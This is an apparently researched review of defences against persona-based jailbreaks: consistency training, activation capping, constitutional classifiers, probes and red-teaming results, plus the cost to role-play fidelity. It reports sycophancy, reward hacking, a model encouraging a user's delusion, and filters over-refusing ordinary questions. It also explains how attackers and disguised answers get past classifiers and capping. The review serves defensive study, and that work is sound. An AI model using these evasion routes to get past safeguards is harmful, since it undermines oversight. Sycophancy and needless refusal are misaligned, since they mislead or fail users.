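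In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested whether consistency training can make a flawed model worse. They trained faults into 108 open models and then applied seven consistency methods. The methods generally reduced two of the faults, gaming a test's scoring and emergent misalignment. But every method made *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, worse more often than better. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to weaken faults that disappear when the prompt changes slightly and reinforce stable ones. None of the faults involved personas, so the rates don't carry over to role-play, but developers still have good reason to check the default assistant thoroughly before using it as a teacher.

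Consistency training can also teach the model to ignore more than the developer intended. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, studied personas that the prompt never explicitly requests. They filled the prompt with innocuous facts about a person, such as a birthplace and a favourite food, until the model began to answer as that person. With 32 facts in the prompt, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters took on harmful figures 93% of the time and benign ones, such as Marie Curie and Shakespeare, 97% of the time. The researchers then trained it to give its ordinary answers despite a list of facts about Hitler. Afterwards it took on none of the 44 characters tested, not even Curie. Training with facts about Gandhi instead had the same result, so the model had learned not to take on any character. A variant that worked on the model's attention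 patterns cut adoption to about half, for harmful and benign figures alike.

Gautam and colleagues count this as a success because the model's answers to questions about power and violence became uniformly safe. It would be a failure for steerable pluralism if it extended to characters that a user openly requests, which they did not test. Their training set had 200 persona examples and 200 general instructions, and apparently no example of a persona that the model should adopt. The harmless role-play in Li and colleagues' training data may have prevented the same outcome in their models.

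A deeper limitation is that the hypothesis covers only requests that are themselves harmful. Suppose a user asks for a letter to a technician at the laboratory about her work. The default assistant writes a courteous letter, while the activist may write threats. Here the persona makes the text harmful, and the default assistant's answer contains no refusal for the activist to copy. Training the activist to match that answer would remove its opinions along with the threats.

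The opposite mistake is possible with the activist's speech. Without the persona, a request for a speech praising break-ins may look harmful, and the default assistant might decline or add several paragraphs of disapproval. If the training set includes that request, the KL term will push the model towards the same reply when it plays the activist. How much the method suppresses viewpoints therefore depends on which requests the developer labels harmful, and Li and colleagues left much of that labelling to WildGuard.

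### Attackers who adapt

A defence can do well against a fixed set of personas and still fail against someone who keeps trying new ones. Li and colleagues tuned their test personas against a different model, Qwen3-Max, so their results don't show what an attacker could find by tuning personas against the finished models. The best evidence on that comes from a closely related method.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to respond consistently however a request is worded. Output-level training teaches the model to reproduce the answer it gives to the plain request, including any written reasoning. Activation-level training uses only the last few tokens before the answer, typically about six, which close the user's turn and open the model's. These tokens are the same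 for every wording, and the training makes the activations at them resemble those the plain request produces.

The researchers applied both methods to five open reasoning models, using about 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones for each. They then trained a separate attacker model by trial and error against each defended model. The attacker rewrote harmful requests in many ways, including with personas. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time against undefended models. Activation-level training cut its success to nearly zero in three of the five models. Output-level training also helped, but much less reliably. The activation-level models scored a few points lower on a test of general knowledge.

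This is a reason for caution about Persona-Invariant Alignment, which compares output probabilities and so is closer to the weaker method. But the comparison is only suggestive, because Persona-Invariant Alignment also adds a preference term that Shah and colleagues did not test. Output-level training has given mixed results elsewhere. Irpan and colleagues found that it stopped more jailbreaks than activation-level training in ordinary chat models, including the closed commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. But when Gautam and colleagues trained a Gemma model with output-level training, its harmful-response rate on a separate set of requests hardly changed, going from 49% to 51%.

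A further experiment suggests why the activation-level method remained effective. Shah and colleagues replaced a defended model's reasoning with text from the undefended version that reasoned toward complying. Models with output-level training often continued from that text and gave the harmful answer, while models with activation-level training still refused. Their refusal was apparently determined before any reasoning began, at about the point in the prompt where Chua and colleagues found that a successful persona leaves the refusal signal weak. Adding the average change in activations to an undefended model also made it refuse, which supports this interpretation.

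*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also uses only 100 harmful requests for training, so these methods can be tried with little data. They do not stop every attack. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers who have access to the model's internals, and it is unclear whether the defence would still work if the model were trained further for another purpose.

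### Setting a floor on the Assistant Axis

Activation capping needs no training examples and no persona-free answer to copy. Lu and colleagues had already shown that steering a model towards its default character made it less likely to answer harmful questions. Ordinary steering adds the same push to every token, whether the model has strayed or not. In the same work they proposed a more selective version, which acts only when the model's position on the Assistant Axis (the average difference between default and role-playing activations) falls below a set level:

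h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation h onto it, and τ is the threshold. If the projection is above the threshold, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ.

Suppose the threshold is 2. A reply in the default assistant's voice might have a projection of 3. Since 3 − 2 is positive, the formula leaves the activation unchanged. In the activist's voice, the projection might drop to −1. Since −1 − 2 is −3, the formula adds 3 times v, which raises the projection to 2. Everything in the activation perpendicular to the axis, such as the subject of the conversation, stays the same at that layer.

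The cap is therefore a minimum, and "floor" would be a clearer name for it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which adapts the technique to stop models from gaming their tests, uses "floor" for a lower limit and "cap" for an upper one.

Lu and colleagues set the floor using projections from 912,000 replies, some from the default assistant and some from models in character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They note that this is roughly the level of an average default reply. That is a little puzzling, because the default assistant lies near one end of the axis. A floor at one layer had little useful effect, so they applied it to a block of neighbouring middle-to-late layers. The best block was layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in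 Llama 3.3 70B.

With these settings, harmful responses to 1,100 persona prompts fell by nearly 60%. The researchers found no overall loss on four tests of ability:

- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions
- MMLU Pro, which covers general knowledge
- GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems
- EQ-Bench, which measures emotional intelligence

Some settings slightly improved the scores. However, Lu and colleagues chose among settings by adding together the changes on all four tests, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. They also chose the best setting using the same kinds of test on which they report its success, which tends to make a result look slightly better than it would on new material.

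The 60% reduction is relative, so it would lower the uncapped harmful response rates from 65.3–88.5% to roughly 26–35%. Persona-Invariant Alignment left about 5%, but it was tested on smaller models with different personas, requests and judges, so the figures don't show which defence is stronger.

### What happens to the character

Steering a model towards its default assistant persona tends to redirect its answer instead of making it refuse. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a model playing an eco-extremist proposed vandalism and cyber attacks, but when steered it proposed boycotts. This is close to a safe completion, because the user still got an answer about opposing businesses that harm the environment, without the criminal methods.

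The same intervention can also change a character's opinions. Lu and colleagues' other example concerns the author who wants women subjugated. Without steering, the model proposed laws giving husbands authority over their wives. With steering, it recommended training programmes for women and efforts to address bias in decision-making, which nearly reversed the character's view. The original answer was objectionable, but the steered one would not help a novelist who wanted a convincing bigot. If steering did the same to the activist, it might remove the instructions for the locks and also turn the speech into a plea for tighter regulation.

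Both examples come from constant steering, so they are only indirect evidence about capping. Lu and colleagues also replayed several conversations with the floor in place. In the one where Qwen played a broker of inside information, the capped model would still take the role, but it pointed the user towards ethical alternatives or refused outright. This is encouraging, but it is one conversation, and the researchers checked for harm, not for how well the model played a broker.

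Capping may be most useful where nobody has assigned a persona. In another replayed conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped model called the user a pioneer, while the capped model responded more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion. When a user confided suicidal thoughts to Llama, the capped version recognised the distress that the uncapped version missed. Persona-Invariant Alignment has no obvious way to handle such cases, because there is no persona to remove and the harm builds up over many messages. However, the replays reused the original user messages, and a real user might have reacted differently to the more careful replies.

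### What the floor can miss

Angels and demons can be equally far from the default assistant, so a floor pulls both back by similar amounts, although only the demon is likely to give dangerous help. None of the four ability tests would reveal this effect on harmless characters, because none involves role-play. EQ-Bench comes closest, but a model can understand other people's feelings well and still play a character badly. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor without measuring how well the model played roles, so a different setting might have preserved harmless characters better at the same level of safety.

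A persona can also weaken refusal without moving the model along the axis. In the example with a floor of 2, an activation that starts at 3 and moves perpendicular to the axis keeps its projection of 3, so capping doesn't change it. Zhong and Li's compliant persona was almost perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, and adding it to Llama-3.1-8B nearly eliminated refusals. They used smaller models than Lu and colleagues and added the persona directly rather than through a prompt, so their result doesn't prove that a prompt could do the same to a capped model, but it suggests an approach an attacker might try. Nobody appears to have published a test in which an attacker adapts to capping.

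The floor doesn't transfer well between languages either. Yoo and colleagues compared the English floor for Qwen3-32B with the model's default state in 31 languages. Only the English default was above it, so in the other 30 languages capping would alter even an ordinary reply with no persona. The correction would be largest in the languages with the least text on the web. They measured average activations without running the capped model, so nobody knows how much the replies would suffer. The direction of the axis seems to be less of a problem. When they steered the model towards the assistant, an axis built in the user's own language did significantly better than the English one at only one of the strengths they tried, and by only 1.8 percentage points. So a developer might be able to keep one axis and set a separate floor for each language.

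Capping also has to run every time the model does. A company that hosts a model can ensure this, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out. Persona-Invariant Alignment is trained into the weights, so it is harder to remove, although further training might undo it.

The main tests of both defences used only open-weight models without reasoning. However, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* applies its caps and floors to every token of a model's reasoning, so capping can at least run during reasoning. A model that reasons in character might produce thousands of tokens below the floor before it answers, and correcting all of them could affect the quality of its reasoning as well as its safety.

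## Classifiers that check the answer, whoever is speaking

Persona-Invariant Alignment and activation capping both change the model that plays the character. A developer can instead leave that model as it is and check the text with a separate *classifier*, which here means a model that scores how likely text is to contain prohibited content. The classifier is not asked to play the activist, so if the activist explains how to defeat the laboratory's lock, it only has to recognise instructions for defeating a lock.

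The classifier receives the role-play only as text to label, so it can give the same instructions the same label whether they come from an activist, a locksmith or the default assistant. A rule about content requires this consistency.

The separation is imperfect, because many classifiers are language models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the request instead of labeling it in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier that missed several harmful requests placed in elaborate stories or role-play, apparently because the long narrative made the signs of harm harder to detect.

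### What the classifier reads, and when

An *input classifier* checks the user's message before the model replies. An *output classifier* checks the reply and blocks it if it contains prohibited content. Suppose that, late in the role-play, the user writes "And what does she do when she reaches the door?" The message looks harmless, but the activist's reply may contain the whole method, so the output classifier is more likely to catch it.

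Some text makes little sense without the rest of the conversation. The test items that GLiGuard missed included fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had labelled unsafe based on the full dialogue. Users can also have a model disguise a harmful answer to look innocent on its own. An *exchange classifier* addresses both problems by reading the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

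To turn a score into a decision, the developer sets a threshold. In the scheme that *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes, the system compares a risk score S(y) for the answer y with a threshold τ, and blocks the answer if

S(y) > τ

Lowering τ catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless exchanges (*false positives*). Even a small false-positive rate matters, because nearly all traffic is harmless. Suppose 100 exchanges in every million are harmful and the classifier catches 95 of them. If it also flags 0.38% of the harmless ones, it will block about 3,800 harmless exchanges, and only one in 41 blocked exchanges will be harmful. If it flags 0.05%, it will block about 500 harmless exchanges, and roughly one in six blocked exchanges will be harmful.

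Most chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a check at the end would come too late. A classifier can instead update its score as the text arrives and stop the answer once the score crosses the threshold.

### Training from a written list

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described a system of this kind at Anthropic, with one classifier for input and another for output. They trained both from a written list of allowed and prohibited content, which they call a constitution. It is a different document from the constitution that describes Claude's character.

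One version of the list covers chemical weapons. It prohibits help with acquiring, producing or deploying the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. It allows school chemistry, the properties of household chemicals and the chemistry of cooking. To keep the classifier narrow, it also allows harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID or counterfeit money. The classifier therefore would not block the activist's instructions for the lock, and a developer who wanted to block them would have to write another list.

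The researchers had a model with no safety training write questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They created more examples by translating and rephrasing these, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the same content in different wordings. When a new threat appears, a team can edit the list of categories and generate new data without first collecting thousands of real conversations.

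Including the allowed categories in training improved detection by more than 40%. A classifier that can't distinguish a school lesson from a weapons recipe needs a high threshold to avoid blocking the lesson, and that threshold lets more recipes through.

The best classifiers came from models that had only been pre-trained, and so had never learned to be the default assistant. Versions built from a trained assistant did worse, probably because they had learned a broader idea of harm that might include any discussion of explosives. However, the input classifier's instructions tell it to interpret a conversation in light of any role that the system prompt assigns, and warn that fictional role-play may contain harmful information.

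Scoring an unfinished answer is harder than scoring a complete one. Sharma and colleagues trained the output classifier to predict, at every token, whether the full answer would turn out to be harmful:

p(t) = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × max(s(1), …, s(t))

Here s(t) is the classifier's estimate at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Training begins with each token's own estimate and gradually shifts to using only the highest estimate so far, because in use a single high estimate stops the answer for good. Using the highest estimate from the start would make early training unstable, since it comes from a single token.

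In a test on 10,000 answers to attempted attacks, the system blocked 96.7%. Only 117 answers revealed harmful information before the output classifier stopped them.

### Paying people to break it

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

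The attackers tried role-play among many other methods. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The most successful reports mainly exploited the scoring with long answers full of tangential detail, so the prototype probably leaked less than the scores suggest. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Refusing that much should make a filter hard to beat, but it is too much for a commercial product.

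Sharma and colleagues then trained a more selective version on the chemical weapons list. In automated tests, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only its trained refusals, and less than 5% against the same model with classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The paid attackers never tested this version, so the evidence that it can withstand determined people is weaker than for the prototype.

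The focus on universal jailbreaks reflects a particular fear, in which a novice needs help with a long chain of steps. In the researchers' illustration, a step succeeds 95% of the time with full help and 50% of the time with half the detail. They assume that an attacker as good as their best red-teamer would get full help on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the others. The chance of success at each step is then

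0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰). As the researchers point out, real steps depend on one another, and someone who fails can ask again. The chance of finishing a short task would also fall proportionally much less. If getting past a lock took two steps, the chance of success would fall only from 90% to 59% under the same assumptions.

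### Checking the answer in context

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the older design again and found that disguised answers could get past it. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues still considered the weakness serious, since someone might find a disguise that reduced accuracy less.

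A single exchange classifier replaced the two classifiers. It scores the prompt, then scores each new batch of tokens in the reply together with all the preceding text. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well when it also received the reply.

Here, a *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half of an unguarded model's detail. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by slightly more than half. That drop could be due to chance. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer roughly one time in five.

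The exchange classifier also appears to have been harder to break. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The two designs guarded different Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. The exchange classifier's main drawback was that it needed 50% more compute.

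### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most exchanges are plainly harmless, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes money. In a *two-stage cascade*, a small classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier in the first cascade cost about a third as much per exchange as the large one, and passed on about 10% of traffic. Compared with running the large classifier on everything, the cost was therefore

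1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier can flag exchanges on weak evidence, since a flag only leads to a closer check by the large classifier. But a harmful exchange that the small classifier misses never reaches the large one. If the small one catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the large one catches 95% of those it receives, together they catch about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

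The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, although more efficient software and a newer large classifier produced much of the saving. Red-teamers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as before. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that uses the chat model's own activations:

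p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h contains the activations at the current token from every layer, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. The chat model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token on a mid-sized open model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

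The probe's training differed from the usual method in two ways. It averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word could not trigger it. It also gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most suspicious, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A history of locks and a guide to defeating them might open with the same harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe to score that paragraph as half suspicious. The weighting lets the probe score the opening as harmless and raise its score when the instructions appear.

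A probe is less independent of the persona than a separate classifier, because it reads the activations of the model playing the persona. It may still work, because a model can still recognize harm when a persona makes it less likely to refuse. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) also found this pattern in three model families. Zhao and colleagues used a model's internal harmfulness signal to build a detector that performed at least as well as Llama Guard. Neither result comes from Anthropic's probe, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report its performance on personas separately.

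When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the final system runs a separate classifier and combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination did better than either one alone, probably because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system. No attack got it to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. In a month-long trial on real Claude traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 classifiers.

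The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues built and tested. Costs are relative to the older design.

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 8.9 | 380 |
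| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 8.8 | 360 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 5.1 | 500 |

The fall from 3,800 refusals to 500 exaggerates the benefit of the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older one, it refused only 730 exchanges per million, and the final system refused more than the cascade did. The saving in computation is much clearer. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and 29 times less than the older design. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%.

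### Where the meaning depends on the speaker

Weapons content suits this method because chemists and treaties have already defined much of what is dangerous. But the 2025 chemical weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level test, compared with 1.5% in an easier one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

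Hate, propaganda and harassment are harder to detect, because the same words can be an attack, a quotation or a joke among friends. Commercial services such as OpenAI's Moderation API cover some of these categories, but *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) warns that fixed categories and limited training data leave gaps for subtle harms and for languages other than English.

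Reclaimed slurs show the difficulty clearly. These are words used against a group that its members now say with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight current models on 300 social media posts labelled by members of the groups concerned. The models' agreement with those labels ranged from slightly worse than chance to weak (Cohen's kappa of −0.10 to 0.30), and was lowest for a slur that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard, the classifier that judged replies in the tests of Persona-Invariant Alignment, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

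The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the annotators assumed that the writer belonged to the group, which a post may not reveal, and WildGuard's developers designed it for conversations with chatbots. But role-play makes the problem worse because a user can give a character any identity. A classifier that accepts the stated identity may let abuse through, while one that ignores it will block honest dialogue.

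Spelling out the policy had limited benefit. Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language did not break its rules. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for hateful ones. The model flagged fewer harmless posts but got no better at distinguishing them from hateful ones. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models sometimes applied a broad notion of danger instead of the criterion they had been given. Some blocked requests that only mentioned a harmful procedure. A filter could therefore block repugnant opinions even when the developer has written a careful rule allowing them.

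Classifiers can also react to who a text is about. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three of them on web sentences that older filters had flagged. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of those mentioning transgender people and 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people. Llama Guard's figures were 38.1% and 21.5%. In a separate sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the classifiers flagged. One sentence simply praised two queer characters as the most compelling in a story. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 91.3% figure is not a normal false-positive rate.

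There is less evidence on dialect. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models, which score replies during training, matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language than on White Mainstream English. Moderation filters are a different kind of model, but one built from similar data might have the same weakness and so treat some characters' speech worse than others'.

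The closest evidence on role-play concerns AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li et al., 2026) tested classifiers on 857 examples of in-character conversation, with harms that included manipulation and controlling behaviour. General-purpose safety classifiers were right 47% to 60% of the time, less often than if they had labelled every example unsafe, which would have been right 62% of the time. A classifier that Liao and colleagues trained for companion chats reached 73.5%, and general chat models acting as judges reached 68% to 72%.

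The test was difficult because many of the safe examples were the harmful conversations cut off just before the first harmful reply. A language model also supplied the labels. Still, the results suggest that a classifier needs examples of in-character speech to judge it well. None of these studies directly tested novels or history lessons, so they don't show how often a classifier would block a villain's dialogue or a historian's quotation.

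### Filters in current products

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with strict filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter flags a request, the service passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered the switch, although the same question worked normally a few days later. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that an immunologist triggered it with standard cancer terminology.

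Anthropic had expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger the fallback. This shows that a developer worried enough about a model's abilities will accept many more false positives than the research system produced. The figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of exchanges, though, because a session can contain many exchanges and the new filters cover more subjects. Passing the request to a weaker model makes each mistake less harmful, since the user still gets an answer.

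OpenAI also checks in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first classifier detects whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and if so, a second one that uses more compute examines it. The activist's politics would not affect this topic filter, but it would send a harmless biology lesson for a second check.

### Combining classifiers with trained refusal

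A classifier doesn't need to catch everything if the model behind it already refuses most harmful requests. If the two fail independently, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer is

share the model answers × share of those answers the classifier misses

Suppose the default assistant answers 2% of harmful requests, the activist answers 60%, and the classifier misses 5% of harmful answers. Users would receive harmful answers to 0.1% of harmful requests to the assistant and 3% of those to the activist. The classifier reduces both figures twentyfold, but the persona still makes a harmful answer 30 times as likely. A developer therefore has good reason to make the model refuse whichever character it plays, even with a classifier in place.

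The two layers don't fail independently, because an attacker can look for requests that get past both. Sharma and colleagues measured each layer's contribution on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, compared with about 14% for a model trained to refuse. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well brought it to 0.5%. These figures probably understate the value of trained refusal, since the attackers had already worded their prompts to avoid it.

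The layers also suit different kinds of harm. A classifier can check for a well-defined weapons method whichever character is speaking. If it does this reliably, the developer has less need to train the model to avoid militants and villains altogether. Whether a threat to a named technician or a story told to someone in distress is harmful depends more on context, and the model itself may handle these cases better through refusal or a safe completion.

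Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers after the conversation to detect attacks. It lets some users work with models that the real-time classifiers don't restrict.

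## What safeguards cost in faithful role-play and perspective-taking

Even if these safeguards stop the activist from explaining how to defeat the laboratory's lock, the user may be disappointed because the character now sounds scripted and has only a superficial grasp of animal rights. The refusal rate and the harmful-response rate would not reveal this problem, so the developer also has to measure *role fidelity*, how accurately a model portrays the character or view that the user asked for.

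### How researchers measure role fidelity

To test how faithfully a model plays a fictional character, researchers usually give it a profile and a scene, then have a judge model compare the reply with the profile. In some tests, the model answers questions about facts the character would know or chooses which of several replies the character would give. To test how faithfully a model represents a real viewpoint, researchers can compare its answers with those of people who hold that viewpoint.

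A safe answer can lower a model's score for staying in character. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to an assigned role, includes a dangerous antagonist in a game. Its scoring rules count sincere sympathy for the players, or any mention of safety rules, as a breach of the role. *Deep Persona* (2026) tests characters with requests that don't suit them, such as asking a therapy patient for a cake recipe. The character passes if it declines in its own voice and fails if it complies or gives a stock refusal. An activist character who wouldn't discuss locks with a stranger, in case the stranger was a police officer, would probably pass both tests, but one who apologised and cited a content policy would fail them.

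### How well models play villains

In November 2025, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether models play wicked characters as well as good ones. They sorted characters from novels into four moral levels and chose 200 from each. Each model received a character's profile and a scene, along with an instruction to perform the part as an expert actor. A judge model then listed every lapse from the character's traits and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

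S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × M + 0.15 × T

Here D is the sum of the severity ratings, M is the worst single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term corrects for longer dialogues, which offer more chances to slip.

In one scene, a cunning queen called Maeve tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model, wrote a contest of hints and provocations, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match. The judge found one lapse by Maeve in GLM-4.6's version, with a severity of 4, and two in Claude's, with severities of 5 and 3. If she spoke ten times in each version, she would score 4.1 in GLM-4.6's and 2.0 in Claude's.

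The table gives the average scores over 18 models, counting reasoning and ordinary modes separately.

| Moral level | Example or description | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-meaning people who use questionable methods | 3.14 |
| Egoists | People who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| Villains | Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

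Most of the drop occurs between the flawed characters and the egoists. Selfishness breaks no content rule, so the drop probably reflects more than an unwillingness to give dangerous help. The pattern was the same whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as someone playing the character. In the seven models that can run with or without reasoning, turning it on lowered the villains' average slightly, from 2.59 to 2.57.

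Among the villains, hypocritical, deceitful and selfish characters received the largest penalties. Yi and colleagues noticed that models often replaced scheming with open aggression, as Claude did with Maeve, and they suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than it discourages anger. The penalties for individual characters fit this idea fairly well. The cold, manipulative Kate in *East of Eden* had an average penalty of 3.70, compared with 1.29 for Francis Begbie, the violent, impulsive brawler in *Trainspotting*.

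But Yi and colleagues did not test the cause. A schemer may be harder to write than a brawler because the model has to keep track of what each character knows and hint at a secret without revealing it. Some of the trait scores also fit their explanation poorly. Developers don't train models to avoid loyalty, yet loyal characters had an average penalty of 3.43 even among the moral paragons, which is higher than the 3.33 for cruel characters among the villains.

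The comparison between models isn't decisive either. Yi and colleagues argue that models with strong safety training, such as the Claude models, have the most trouble playing villains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did fall from 3.37 for flawed but good characters, the highest score of any model, to 2.56 for villains, a larger drop than average. However, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored lower on villains than any Claude model. Yi and colleagues also relied on the models' reputations for safety instead of measuring it.

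### Whether training causes the loss

Comparing the same model before and after a stage of training is a better way to look for a cause. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters whose developers publish intermediate versions. The first had learned to follow instructions, and the second had then gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the replies that people or other judges prefer.

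| Character fidelity, higher is better | Moral characters | Immoral characters |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.88 | 13.44 |
| After preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 |

Before preference training, the gap in fidelity between moral and immoral characters was small enough to be chance. Afterwards, fidelity to immoral characters had fallen by nearly half, while fidelity to moral ones had risen slightly. A further stage of training did not close the gap. This is the strongest evidence that training reduces fidelity, although it comes from one family of models. Preference training also teaches much besides safety, such as a helpful and pleasant manner, so the result doesn't show that refusal training in particular caused the drop.

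Jun and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations. They wrote standard-format profiles for 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and tested five open models. A character's fame and the profile's layout made little difference. When they rewrote moral characters' profiles to make them immoral, scores on a test of long group scenes fell by about 20 points in both models they tried. Changing only the motivations produced roughly half of that drop. The models still portrayed personality traits such as extraversion well, so a model might give the activist the right temper but the wrong aims.

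The judge model could have caused part of the gap by scoring nicer replies higher. In one of the two tests, one of the five scores rewards avoiding toxic language, so a model that plays a villain faithfully may lose points. The other test has no such score but also showed a clear gap, and human raters agreed with the overall trend.

### What happens when models practise villains

Fidelity and safety can also conflict in the other direction, when a developer trains a model to play villains better. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, studied this conflict in February 2025. They first gave nine models a set of safety questions and a set of role-play questions, and turned the two average scores, S for safety and U for role-play, into shares:

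safety share = eˢ / (eˢ + eᵁ)

role-play share = eᵁ / (eˢ + eᵁ)

The safety and role-play shares that Tang and colleagues report always add up to 1, so one must fall whenever the other rises. They describe the results as a significant trade-off in every model, but the measure can't show that safety reduces role-play quality. It shows only whether a model does relatively better on safety or role-play. A model that scored 0.8 for safety and 0.6 for role-play would have a safety share of about 0.55, and so would a much worse model that scored 0.4 and 0.2.

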